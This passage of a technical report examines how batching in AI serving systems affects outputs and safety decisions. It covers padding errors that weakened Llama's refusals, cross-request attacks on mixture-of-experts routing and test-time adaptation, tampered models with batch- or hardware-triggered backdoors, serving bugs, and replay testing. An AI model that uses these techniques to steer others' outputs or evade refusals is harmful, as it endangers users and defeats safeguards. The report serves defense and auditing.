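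Study D would be fairly easy to repeat on some of these models. The vLLM project lists several it has tested with its batch-invariant mode, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. In a stronger replication, researchers would choose the prompts before seeing which ones flip, confirm from the server's records which requests ran together, and have at least two people review the changed answers.

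On current evidence, batching is a small risk to refusal compared with aggressive quantization. Banterhearts Research Lab found that quantizing models to the lowest precision it tested reduced safety by 35 percentage points, while batching changed a few tenths of a percent of labels. An operator with limited time would do better to test how quantization affects refusals first.

### Unmasked padding and prompts with several questions

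A programming error can have a much larger effect on refusal. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) placed up to 128 padding tokens before each prompt and deliberately left them unmasked, so the model treated them as part of the text. With fewer than 32 padding tokens, Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused harmful requests. With 128, it gave harmful answers to 77.5% of the 200 requests, according to a safety classifier.

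The experiment left padding unmasked, so it does not measure ordinary batching, which masks padding or avoids it. But in a padded batch with the same error, one long request could weaken the refusals of shorter ones. Himelstein and colleagues note that developers can cause this error by omitting the attention mask in a widely used Hugging Face library.

In-context batching, which puts several questions into one prompt, can also weaken refusal. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) reports that as the number of questions grew, the models' activations moved closer to those for harmless prompts, and a measure of their internal refusal signal fell.

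## Security implications of a shared batch

An attacker would design co-batched requests to interfere with another user's result. Nobody did this in the experiments on classifiers and refusals, so their flip rates are a poor guide to deliberate harm. Researchers have built attacks in which one user changes another's result, reads another's text or delays another's request. Most of these attacks need access that an ordinary customer of an AI service doesn't have.

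### Adding images to a batch

In 2023, Wu and colleagues attacked image classifiers that adapt to each batch using its statistics. Their attacker knows the model's weights, can read every image in the batch and can add more. A malicious insider might have this much access. The attacker tries to make the model give a chosen wrong label to someone else's image without changing that image.

The researchers tested six adaptation methods on batches of 200 images. ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects, and CIFAR-10-C contains much smaller images with the same kinds of effects. The table gives the range of success rates across the six methods.

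| Malicious images out of 200 | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58–81% | not reported |
| 10 | 93–99% | 23–26% |
| 20 | 100% | 46–55% |
| 40 | not reported | 83–93% |

When 5% of the images were malicious, the attack almost always worked on ImageNet-C but only about a quarter of the time on CIFAR-10-C. It was also weaker on a network with fewer batch-normalization layers.

Wu and colleagues tried several defenses. Training models to resist manipulated images lowered the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points when eight images were malicious, but the attack still worked more than 70% of the time with 32. Mixing the live statistics with the stored ones also helped. The best combination roughly halved the success rate with little loss of accuracy, but an attacker could still overcome it by adding more images.

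Park and colleagues found a stronger defense in 2024, called MedBN. It replaces the batch mean with the median, which a minority of extreme values can't move far. With one simple adaptation method, MedBN cut the attack's success rate from 97.8% to 0.4% on ImageNet-C and from 84% to 19% on CIFAR-10-C, even though the attacker knew about the defense. Without an attack, MedBN raised the error rate from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C and by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10-C.

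The guarantee covers only the median, and it fails once the attacker controls half the values. Suppose a channel holds the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attacker replaces the 4 with 1,000. The mean jumps from 2 to 201.2, while the median stays at 2. But MedBN computes the variance by averaging the squared distances from the median, so the variance rises from 2 to about 199,000. The value 3 then normalizes to 0.002 instead of 0.71. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the variance step, but it reduced accuracy substantially.

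Neither defense makes the requests independent. The median still depends on the rest of the batch, so ordinary traffic could change the label on an honest user's request.

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that the earlier work overstated the danger. A cloud customer can't normally read other customers' images or see the current weights of a model that changes with every batch. Su and colleagues therefore gave their attacker only the original weights and the model's answers to the attacker's own images. With this limited access, a modified version of Wu and colleagues' attack raised the average error on other users' ImageNet-C images from 60.3% to 62.8%.

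These figures aren't directly comparable with the success rates in the table, which count how often one chosen image got one chosen label. Wu and colleagues also measured overall error rates, though on less distorted images. With 10% malicious images, their attack raised the error rate of the adaptation method TENT from 45% to 75%. The contrast suggests that much of the original attack's effectiveness came from the attacker's ability to read the other images in the batch.

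Su and colleagues designed a new attack for these tighter rules, and simple adaptation methods remained vulnerable to it. The attack raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to 73.9%. CoTTA and ROID, which change the model more gradually, lost about one percentage point of accuracy or less. An operator who needs adaptation can therefore reduce the risk considerably by choosing a method that updates the model gradually.

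### Taking another user's places at an expert

Hayes and colleagues attacked a language model that limits how many tokens each expert can process. Their attacker writes seven of the eight requests in a batch and controls the order, always putting the other user's request last, where its tokens are most likely to be over the experts' limits. The attacker can also see the model's output scores and run the batch many times.

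The researchers modified Mixtral-8x7B so that each expert could take up to 38 of the batch's 96 tokens, then asked it to solve 1 + 1. Before the attack, the model gave "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%. When the batch included the attacker's requests, "1" became the most likely answer.

This answer was unusually easy to change. The margin was only about six percentage points, partly because the researchers used a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. They also tried the same malicious batch on two other sums. It changed one answer and lowered the probability of the correct answer to the other by 1.5 points.

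The attack failed on the unmodified Mixtral, which does not limit how many tokens each expert can take. It also failed when the limit was at least half of the batch's tokens, and when the target request came first instead of last. Large models now usually keep every expert assignment when they serve users, so the attack mainly matters for services that add a limit to save time.

Hayes and colleagues tested three countermeasures: shuffling the batch, giving the experts more places, and choosing experts partly at random. Each one stopped the attack, but the researchers warn that none guarantees protection, because they tested only one inefficient attack on one target and a better attack might succeed. Serving the model without a limit on the experts' places prevents the problem entirely.

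Shuffling also has a drawback for honest users. If experts can still run out of places, the random order affects which tokens get one, so the same eight requests could give different answers when they run again. Random expert selection has the same problem. Both defenses reduce an attacker's control over the result, but they also make it harder for an auditor to reproduce.

For sensitive requests, Hayes and colleagues suggest running the batch twice in different orders and investigating any large difference. This doubles the computation for those requests, and two matching answers wouldn't prove that the other requests had no effect.

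### Recovering another user's message

If a stranger's text can change your result, your result contains some information about that text. Yona and colleagues used this to recover secret messages from a model with expert-choice routing, in which each expert selects its tokens from the whole batch.

The assumed attacker has a copy of the model, controls where every request goes in the batch, and can repeatedly run the same secret message alongside new requests. On a real service, another user would normally send that message only once.

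The researchers used only the first two layers of Mixtral, changed the routing method, and reduced the precision of the router's weights to make the attack easier. The secrets were the 1,000 most common English words, and the attacker knew they contained only lowercase letters. The attack fully recovered 996 of the words, using an average of up to about 100 queries per character.

It also needed much more computation on the attacker's own copy of the model. For a model with *D* layers and *N* experts per layer, each guess has 2^(*DN*) possible routes to check. Two layers of eight experts give 65,536 routes, and each additional layer multiplies that by 256. Yona and colleagues say the attack is currently infeasible against real systems, but they expect others could make it more efficient.

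They propose defenses but don't test them. Keeping different users' tokens from competing for the same experts would remove the leak. Adding randomness to the routing, the batch order or the experts' capacity would only make the leak harder to exploit.

### Models altered before deployment

An attacker who can tamper with a model can create a link between requests instead of finding an existing one. Küchler and colleagues show that the attacker could add this link to the model's structure before the operator installs it, for example in a converted copy of a popular model uploaded to a public website. The altered model behaves normally until the attacker sends a request containing a hidden signal. It can then give the attacker another user's answer, replace that answer, or steer it in a chosen direction.

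Reading and replacing answers always work once the signal arrives, because the altered model copies data between requests. Steering is less predictable. The researchers tested it on three models with 2–8 billion parameters, altering one or two layers at a time. With the best choice of layers, each model refused all 100 ordinary texts, whereas the unaltered models refused 0%, 11% and 29% of them.

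The researchers used a crude test for refusals, counting any answer that contained "sorry", and they didn't try to turn refusals into compliance. But the experiment shows that, in a tampered model, one user's request can directly change a safety decision about another's. Steering also made a model repeat the other user's prompt in 88–100% of tests with the best layers.

This attacker doesn't control how the server forms batches, so targeting a particular person would be difficult. The attack would affect whoever happened to share the batch. Küchler and colleagues recommend getting models from trusted sources and using their Batch Isolation Checker, which looks for connections between users' data. Its proof covers only the input sizes it checks, so an operator has to check every size used in production.

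*Capacity Overflow* (2026) describes a later attack on image-recognition models with mixture-of-experts layers, in which the batch size triggers a hidden behavior. Ordinary changes in load are enough to activate it, so no malicious request has to share the batch. An evaluation that uses only one batch size could miss the behavior.

Hardware can play the same role. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, altered image classifiers so that a chosen image got different labels on different NVIDIA GPUs. The altered model puts the image almost exactly on the boundary between two labels, where small rounding differences between GPUs can decide which label it gets. The attack worked in more than 94% of attempts for nearly every pair of GPUs, and the models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

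Full precision didn't prevent the attack, although it had kept ordinary classifiers' labels stable when the batch size changed. A wide average margin doesn't protect an image whose margin someone has deliberately reduced. The attack became unreliable when it targeted more than four images at once. The researchers ran the images through the model one at a time to exclude batch effects, so the results show what rounding can do in a tampered model, but not how often batching triggers it.

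### What an ordinary customer can do

An ordinary customer can't read other people's requests, alter the model or arrange the batch. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that such a customer could still cause. Their tool, GRIEF, sends valid requests to a server in many combinations and timings, and checks for crashes, delays and wrong answers. It found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, whose developers have confirmed ten.

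One confirmed fault let a request use stored intermediate values from another request. The researchers measured the effect by giving Qwen3-8B math problems alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that exploited the fault. The answers were stable in the first two conditions. In the third, the model often gave a fluent but wrong answer, with no error message.

The attacker couldn't choose what the wrong answer would be. When the researchers replaced the attacker's text with two unrelated texts, the affected answers stayed bit-for-bit identical. The fault depended on when the requests ran, not on what the attacker wrote. Developers can fix this bug without changing the model, unlike live batch statistics or expert limits, which link requests by design.

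Another fault let one attacker delay other clients' requests. Eight clients normally got the first token of an answer in about 12 milliseconds. While the attacker kept sending a certain kind of valid request, only 16 of the eight clients' requests got a first token in 47 minutes, and half of those waited more than 18 seconds. Service returned to normal when the attacker stopped.

One customer's load can delay other users even without a bug. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes an attack on vLLM's default settings that requires only ordinary customer access. Operators can weaken it by limiting each customer's usage, making queues fairer, setting strict caps on length, and letting small requests go ahead of large ones that are waiting for memory.

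Later research on mixture-of-experts models has also studied attacks that delay answers rather than change them. *RepetitionCurse* (2025) reports that an attacker can make a model send all of a request's tokens to the same few experts, overloading them. The attacker can't choose which experts, or which GPUs hold them. In a two-GPU test, the attack caused no delay in layers where the overloaded experts were on separate GPUs.

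A delay can affect what happens to a comment even though it doesn't change the moderation label. The operator has to decide in advance whether to publish, hold or reject a comment if the classifier doesn't return a label in time.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The table compares the access that each attack requires with what it can achieve.

| Work | Attacker's access | Control over the batch | Result |
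|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Model weights and everyone's images | Adds images to the target's batch | Chosen label for a chosen image |
| Su and colleagues | Original weights and answers to own images | Adds images to the shared stream | More errors for other users |
| Hayes and colleagues | Output scores | Writes all other requests and sets their order | One wrong answer from a modified model |
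| Yona and colleagues | A copy of the model | Sets positions and repeats the secret message | Short messages recovered from a modified model |
| Küchler and colleagues | Changes the model before deployment | Only sends requests | Stolen, replaced or steered answers |
| *Capacity Overflow* | Tampers with the model | None needed | Hidden behavior at some batch sizes |
| Zhao and colleagues (GRIEF) | Ordinary account | Only the timing of requests | Unpredictable wrong answers, delays and crashes |
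| *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* | Ordinary account | Only the timing of requests | Delays |

In these works, the demonstrated attacks from an ordinary account cause delays, crashes and wrong answers that the attacker can't choose. The attacks that control a result precisely require either unusual access or a tampered model. None of the works shows an ordinary customer choosing the moderation label or refusal that another customer receives from an unmodified language model.

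Batch placement is the hardest assumption to meet on a large service. If a service assigns requests at random among 100 copies of a model, one malicious request has a 1% chance of reaching the same copy as a particular stranger's request. The chance that seven independent requests all do so is 1 in 100 trillion, and they would also need to run at the same moment and in the right order. An attacker could improve the odds by sending more requests, but would have to pay for them and might reach a usage limit. A small private service with one copy of the model offers much less protection.

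For most operators, a tampered model is probably a more serious risk than a malicious user whose requests share a batch on an untampered one. Operators can also do more about tampering, by checking where the model came from and testing it under the conditions in which it will be used.

### Evaluations

Batch effects also matter without an attacker. Developers often test a model one prompt at a time, but in the refusal experiments even a batch of two changed the text of about 12% of answers. Kadadekar therefore treats the batch condition as something that may affect safety, while engineers usually consider only its effect on speed.

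How much this matters depends on what the test is for. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 prompts and batching changes the safety labels of 16 of them, or 0.16%, the rough corrected estimate from the first refusal study. If eight labels change in each direction, the overall refusal rate stays the same, and if all 16 change in one direction, it moves by only 0.16 percentage points.

A test at batch size one can give a good estimate of the overall refusal rate, but it doesn't guarantee that the deployed service will refuse a particular prompt. If a policy names 20 requests that the model must never answer, the developer needs to run those requests on production hardware and software, at several levels of load. Developers should also be cautious about small differences between two model versions, because a gap of 0.1 points could come from the serving conditions.

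### Appeals and audits

If a user appeals the removal of a comment and the classifier accepts the comment on a second run, the comment may be too close to the threshold for the model to decide reliably. The change doesn't necessarily mean that the first decision was recorded incorrectly or that the second is more correct.

An exact replay would need the same model, software, hardware and batch shape. To replay a chatbot's answer, the platform would need a record of the batch shape at every token.

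If the content of the batch matters, the platform would also have to keep the other users' messages, which creates a privacy problem. With test-time adaptation, earlier batches have already changed the model, so the platform would still need a copy of the model from just before the decision or a record of everything since its last reset.

Outputs can differ even when the random seed is fixed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports on thousands of answers from OpenAI's API, generated with fixed seeds. Differences were rare and occurred mostly at a few token positions. An auditor could therefore expect most tokens to match, but shouldn't treat every mismatch as evidence of tampering.

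GRIEF uses margins to separate harmless mismatches from faults. It finds the first token where the replay differs from the original output and compares how likely the two tokens were in the replay. If they were nearly tied, GRIEF attributes the mismatch to rounding. If the original token was much less likely, it reports a possible fault.

This rule makes sense for finding bugs, but an appeal needs a different one. A near tie that an engineer considers harmless can still decide whether a user's comment stays online. A near tie also doesn't rule out tampering, because the attack by Möller and colleagues works by creating one. If an investigator checks the disputed image on a different GPU from the one used in production, the altered model may give the correct label.

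Rerunning the classifier is therefore a poor way to settle an appeal about a borderline comment. A person can instead judge the comment against the policy. If the platform recorded the original score and its distance from the threshold, the reviewer can also check whether a small numerical change could have reversed the decision.

### Retries

A retried request can get a different safety decision because it may run in a different batch. Many programs automatically resend requests after a timeout. If a program also resends blocked requests and stops as soon as one passes, the variation will tend to increase approvals, even if batching itself makes neither outcome more likely.

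A platform can avoid making different decisions about identical text by saving its decision and reusing it when someone submits the same text under the same policy and model version. A wrong decision would then persist until someone reviewed it. Reusing decisions works better for classifiers than for chatbots, whose answers also vary because of random sampling.

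## Evidence from released models and live services

Researchers can inspect a released model's files, but they can usually test a live service only by sending it requests. The files show that some public models let one request in a batch affect another. Live services also vary in their answers to the same request, though outsiders can rarely tell why.

### Links between requests in public model files

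Küchler and colleagues ran their checker, which traces whose data can reach which output, on public models. The models were stored in ONNX, a format for moving models between programs. They took all 519 permissively licensed repositories from the ONNX Community on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. To avoid near-duplicates, they kept only the 8-bit integer and 16-bit floating-point versions, which left 1,680 files.

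| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved free of leakage between batch entries | 361 | 21.5% |
| Found to leak through dynamic quantization | 269 | 16.0% |
| Not settled | 1,050 | 62.5% |

The checker could give a result only for files that passed a validity check, had tensor sizes the researchers could fix in advance, had a recognizable batch dimension, and used only operations the checker had rules for. Files without a result could be safe or unsafe, and some may not support batching at all. The survey therefore gives a minimum of 16% for this collection and no useful maximum. The share would probably be different in a collection with fewer 8-bit files, because dynamic quantization caused all the leaks the checker found.

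A file "leaks" if one request's data could influence another's output. In all 269 files, this could happen through an operation that sets an 8-bit scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. Another request in the batch might not change that scale, and even if the scale changes, the label can stay the same, as most labels did in the tests by Kasa and colleagues.

The survey analyzed the files' operations and did not count changed decisions or try to extract anyone's data. Küchler and colleagues describe the leakage as potentially difficult to exploit. The risk also depends on how an operator uses a file. If a server runs each request alone, or batches only one customer's requests, the link can't connect different customers' requests.

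A proof of no leakage does not cover rounding, so the scores from the other 361 files could still vary slightly with batch size.

### Repeated calls to hosted services

The companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish their model files, so outsiders test the models by repeatedly sending the same prompt with settings that should remove randomness, such as temperature 0 or a fixed seed. Atil and colleagues did this in 2024, and Kasa and colleagues cite the study as evidence that hosted models' answers vary even under these settings. The answers still differed after a program converted them into task labels, so the variation wasn't only in wording. The study is two years old, so its rates may not apply to current services.

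Two newer measurements, described earlier, found fairly small differences. The 2025 study tested OpenAI's API with fixed seeds, and Xie and Alanwar had a closed model judge the same groups of comments twice.

The test by Xie and Alanwar is closer to live moderation, but the comments shared a prompt, so one changed verdict could influence later ones. The test therefore doesn't give a flip rate for ordinary single-comment requests. The grouping of requests into batches was not visible in either study.

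Providers have not promised identical answers to identical requests. In 2025, Anthropic warned in its API reference that results would not be fully deterministic even at temperature 0. OpenAI said in its reference that its seed setting did not guarantee determinism, and told developers to watch a "system fingerprint" returned with each answer for signs of changes to its servers. A changed fingerprint can help explain a different answer, but the fingerprint doesn't show how many requests were in the batch.

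### Why outsiders can't isolate the batch

Two identical calls can run on different hardware as well as in different batches. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs (Willison, 2025). Anthropic says it holds these platforms to strict equivalence standards, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). But equivalent quality doesn't require bit-for-bit identical results, so a borderline answer could still depend on which chip produced it.

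Kasa and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Pape and colleagues changed only the serving software and kept the weights, prompts, settings and hardware the same. Benchmark scores moved by several percentage points, and by 16.6 in the most extreme case. A provider that updates its software between two calls could therefore cause a larger change than the batch does.

A provider may send overflow traffic to another type of chip or another data center, so comparing quiet and busy hours doesn't isolate the effect of batching. Sending many copies of a prompt at once doesn't guarantee that they share a batch, because the provider may spread them over many machines.

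Changes to the product around a model can also look like changes to the model. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes that affected its coding tool and two related products:

- a different default for how much the model reasons before answering
- a caching optimization that dropped the model's earlier reasoning
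- a system prompt change meant to make answers less wordy

None of these changes affected the API, so a developer who sent identical prompts there would have missed the problem. A developer who used the coding tool might have blamed the model or the servers' load.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the batch only if they have the provider's internal records or run their own server. The best evidence about causes therefore comes from open models, where they can change only the kernels and keep everything else fixed.

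### The conjecture about GPT-4

One conjecture from 2023 is that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0 because its experts had limited capacity, so other users' tokens could take places that a user's tokens needed.

Other requests in a batch could have affected GPT-4's outputs, but the public evidence doesn't establish that they did. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's architecture, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had experts or whether those experts could reach capacity. Küchler and colleagues write that some widely used mixture-of-experts designs already break the isolation between requests, citing Hayes and colleagues and Yona and colleagues. Both groups had to modify Mixtral to produce the effect, so their experiments show that such routing can cause it but don't show that it happened in GPT-4.

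Varying answers aren't strong evidence for the conjecture either, because rounding can also cause them. In the Thinking Machines Lab test, changing the kernels removed all the variation in a mixture-of-experts model's answers. A capacity limit is very unlikely to have caused that variation, because changing the kernels wouldn't have stopped full experts from rejecting tokens. The conjecture could still be right about GPT-4, but only OpenAI's records of how it served the model could settle the question.

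### A production fault that depended on batch size

The clearest public example of batch size affecting a live service comes from Anthropic. The company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

| Fault | Effect | Reported link to batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | None |
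| Misconfigured TPU servers | The model sometimes wrote tokens that should have been very rare, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer | None |
| Faulty token selection on TPUs | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token | Occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations |

The token-selection fault arose after the model had calculated its probabilities. Claude draws each token from the most likely candidates, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a limit such as 0.99. Sorting every possible token is slow when a model is spread across many chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate operation to find the top candidates. Any mistakes were supposed to be limited to the least likely tokens, but at some batch sizes the operation returned completely wrong results.

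Anthropic had unknowingly hidden this fault in December 2024 with a workaround for another problem, in which the most probable token occasionally disappeared at temperature 0. The TPU compiler was running some operations at higher precision than others, so they could rank different tokens first. In August 2025, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause of that problem, and the removal exposed the fault in the approximate operation.

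A wide margin protects a decision against small rounding differences, but not against a fault like this. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to a first token that would begin a refusal, 6% to one that would begin an answer, and 4% to a third. If the software discards the refusal token, the other two rise to 60% and 40%, and the model would probably start to comply with a request it would normally refuse. McAllister describes no such case.

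Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and considered it likely that some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests were affected too. The postmortem doesn't give the number of answers that changed because of batch size. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, but the fault also varied with which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The postmortem mentions batch size but not the text of the other requests, so this is evidence of shape dependence.

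Anthropic's usual checks, including its safety evaluations, did not reveal the degradation users reported. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so many answers still looked reasonable. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since switched to an exact operation, which is slightly less efficient, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

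The routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and, after a routine change to load balancing, 16% in the worst hour. Once a request had reached the wrong kind of server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so an outsider who sent the same prompt several times in a row could have received consistent answers and concluded that nothing was wrong.

Anthropic says in the postmortem that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status report on the same incident, says only that the company doesn't do so intentionally. Both statements are compatible with accidental batch effects. The status report lists the affected models and dates but doesn't mention batch size, so someone who read only that report would not have known that batching was involved.

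### Answers that seemed to belong to other users

Some reports describe a more obvious failure, in which one person appears to receive another's data. On June 5, 2026, users of Claude's API said they were getting answers to prompts they hadn't sent. cside's *AI API security* (2026), a blog post from a web-security software vendor, collected these accounts and noted that Anthropic had not confirmed them. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption*, Anthropic's incident report described elevated errors on five models and did not mention any data exposure.

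Even if the users were right, a more obvious explanation than a batch effect would be that the server calculated every answer correctly and then delivered one to the wrong person. OpenAI had a confirmed failure of this kind in March 2023, when canceled requests triggered a bug in the software that connected ChatGPT to a shared cache. Some users saw the titles of other people's chats, and the bug may have exposed billing details for about 1.2% of paying subscribers. The error happened outside the model, so batch-invariant kernels would not have prevented it.

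A similar delivery error could attach one comment's moderation label to another comment. The platform would then receive a wrong decision for the second comment, even though the classifier had labeled both correctly.

Content that looks like another user's may have been invented by the model. In *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported unfamiliar file paths that seemed to come from a real project. Cursor replied that the model had made them up. Models can invent convincing names and paths, so an outsider can't tell from the text alone whether this explanation is right.

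The fault that GRIEF found in serving software is better evidence that one request can corrupt the calculation for another, because the developers confirmed it. However, researchers demonstrated it on a test server, not in an incident that affected real users.

### Live moderation decisions

There appears to be no public record of a live moderation decision that changed because of another request in the same batch. The incident reports above don't describe one, and the tests of hosted services found changes but could not identify their cause.

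The lack of reported cases is weak evidence of how often a batch changes a safety decision, because such a case would be very hard to notice. A user normally sees one decision and has no second result to compare it with, and the operator mostly watches averages. An operator who suspected the batch would still have to run the same comment on the same system, once in its original batch and once in another, to show that the batch made the difference.

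Batch size alone has probably changed some live decisions. Serving software with default settings routinely gives the same comment slightly different scores at different batch sizes, and a large platform judges enough comments that some will fall almost exactly on a threshold. If a platform moderated a billion posts a month and batching flipped one decision in a million, 1,000 decisions would change every month. That rate is hypothetical, and no operator appears to have published a real one. It is less certain that the text of a stranger's request has ever changed a live decision, because that requires the operator to use a design that lets one request's content affect another's score, such as a shared 8-bit scale.

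## Testing whether a decision can be reproduced

An operator who suspects that the batch changed a moderation label can inspect the model's files, which can prove that no data passes between requests. They can also rerun the comment in a different batch on a server they control, which can show that the batch changes that particular decision. An outside customer can only send the comment to the service again and compare the answers. This can show that the answers vary, but rarely why.

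### Tracing data through the model's graph

An ONNX file describes a model as a graph of operations, each of which takes arrays of numbers and passes its results to the next. The Batch Isolation Checker, which Küchler and colleagues used in their survey of public models, follows each user's data through this graph without processing any real requests. It works in three stages:

1. The checker numbers the users in a batch and attaches each user's number, called an ownership label, to every value in that user's input. The model's weights get a neutral label because they belong to no user.
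2. It goes through the operations in order and works out which labels each result inherits.
3. It compares the labels on each output with the label of the user who should receive it. If any other user's label is there, the checker flags the model.

An operation that changes one value at a time keeps each value's label, and one that only rearranges values moves the labels with them. Adding two values combines their labels. A matrix multiplication or a maximum gives each result the combined labels of all the values used to compute it.

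In a large batch, a full list of labels for every value would take too much memory. The checker therefore keeps only the smallest and largest label. When values with the labels (a, b) and (c, d) meet, the result gets

(min(a, c), max(b, d))

Combining the neutral label, (+∞, −∞), with any other pair leaves that pair unchanged. A value that depends only on user 2 has the pair (2, 2), even after the model multiplies it by a weight. If the model then combines it with a value from user 5, the pair becomes (2, 5). This pair doesn't show whether users 3 and 4 also contributed, but the checker only has to detect whether a value depends on more than one user, which is true exactly when the two numbers differ. Later operations can't make the numbers equal again, because the minimum never rises and the maximum never falls.

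Suppose two users share a batch, and a layer sets one 8-bit scale from the batch's smallest and largest values. Either user could have supplied those values, so the scale gets the pair (1, 2). The layer uses that scale to convert every activation, so every activation gets (1, 2) too, and the checker flags the model. If each user had a separate scale, the pairs would stay at (1, 1) and (2, 2).

The check took less than 30 minutes for even the most complex models in the survey, and operators need to run it only once for each version of a model and each set of input sizes. Passing the check establishes that no text from one user can affect another's output through the graph at those sizes, which a finite number of trial runs can't establish.

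The proof does not cover rounding, because the graph doesn't specify the order in which a kernel adds numbers. The checker also can't handle models whose array sizes depend on the data, or models whose operations are chosen at run time. It assumes that the server forms batches, stores cached values and returns answers correctly, so it would miss a bug that lets one request read another's stored values or sends an answer to the wrong person.

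A check of the kernels' source code can fill part of the gap on rounding. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, describe a tool that looks for any path from the batch size to a setting that controls the order of addition. In one attention kernel they examined, the code calculates the number of pieces in each sum from the batch size. If every request has 100 pages (blocks) of stored text, the formula gives these results:

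| Requests in the batch | Pieces per sum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64 |
| 8 | 9 |
| 32 | 3 |

Bao and colleagues found that 19 of 83 published AI-written kernels that process batches gave results that depended on the batch. They also compared ways of finding such kernels on a separate set of 200. Source-code analysis found 83% of the violations of batch invariance, running the kernels in several batches found only 55%, and together they found 92%. A kernel may change its method at a batch size the tester didn't try, so matching results at a few sizes are weak evidence of batch invariance.

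### Replaying a request on a controlled server

A tester who controls the server can replay a request in different batches, changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | The system isn't run-to-run deterministic |
| Batch size | The request and the padded width | Dependence on shape |
| The request's slot | The other requests and all lengths | Dependence on position |
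| The other requests' text | Their number and lengths | Dependence on content |
| The other requests' lengths | Their number | Dependence on shape, if the text test found no effect |

Kasa and colleagues followed this pattern in their experiments. If the reference run for a comparison was missing, they discarded the comparison instead of using a run from another batch size.

A tester should first repeat the run with nothing changed, because a few kernels vary from run to run. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested a range of open models and found that repeated runs matched bit for bit, except with some integer-quantized models. The mismatches came from a kernel that used atomic adds. A quantized version of Qwen3-8B gave repeatable results with one vLLM kernel but not with another. With the second kernel, a tester who compared one run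 of a request alone with one run in a batch could mistake ordinary variation for a batch effect.

Replaying a prompt can also change how the server processes it. Many servers use prefix caching, which stores the calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins the same way. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that turning prefix caching on changed the text of 30–52% of answers to math problems with a shared opening, depending on the model. A tester should turn it off or start every run with the same cache contents.

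One round of tests isn't enough. Verma ran a prompt on Qwen3-8B alone and in four batches. In a batch of eight copies, the answer diverged from the lone run at token 58, but in batches of 32 and 128 copies it matched. When Verma repeated all the runs five times, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer every time. The original result shows that the answer can change, but not that batches of eight are especially risky.

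A useful test includes short and long prompts and widely spaced batch sizes, including those that occur in production. Cankaya found that neighboring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical results. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected how the model processed the prompt, although it could still affect how the model generated the answer. The text of the other requests did not affect the result in any of Cankaya's experiments.

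The tester should compare bits, scores and decisions separately. Comparing bits catches the smallest changes, and the size of a score change can point to its cause. In tests of models that turn text into lists of numbers, *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that changing the batch size in PyTorch changed a number by at most about 0.0000001 at full precision and 0.0001 in fp16 on a GPU. With dynamic 8-bit quantization, changing the other inputs in the batch changed a number by as much as 0.03, 300 times the fp16 difference. If a similar model shows a change that large, the tester should check whether inputs in the batch share a quantization scale.

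When a model generates text, the scores from two runs stop being comparable once the runs produce different tokens. Cankaya solved this by feeding both runs the same tokens at every step, regardless of what each would have produced.

A comparison of decisions should count changes in both directions. In another of Verma's tests, prefix caching changed the text of 47% of Qwen3-8B's answers to math problems. It turned 1.5% of answers from correct to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to correct, so average accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

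### Confirming which requests ran together

Requests sent at the same moment may not share a batch. In a study of batch content, Kadadekar could confirm only 22.1% of the intended batches from the records, so any real effect could have been diluted.

The tester needs the scheduler's log to know which requests shared a forward pass, because response times can only suggest that requests overlapped. For every step, the log must include each request's ID, the number of tokens it contributed, and whether the model was reading its prompt or generating its answer. The tester can then discard comparisons in which the intended batch didn't form.

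A classifier that reads a text in one pass needs only one such check. For a chatbot, the tester has to check every step up to the point where the two answers diverge. The tester can ignore later steps because a request that joins the batch after the model has written "I can't help with that" did not cause those words.

It also helps to include a case that should fail, such as a model that uses one dynamic 8-bit scale for the whole batch. If replacing the other requests never changes that model's scores, the test probably isn't forming the intended batches, and an unchanged score from another model is little evidence that its decisions can be reproduced.

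### Tests that don't need a correct answer

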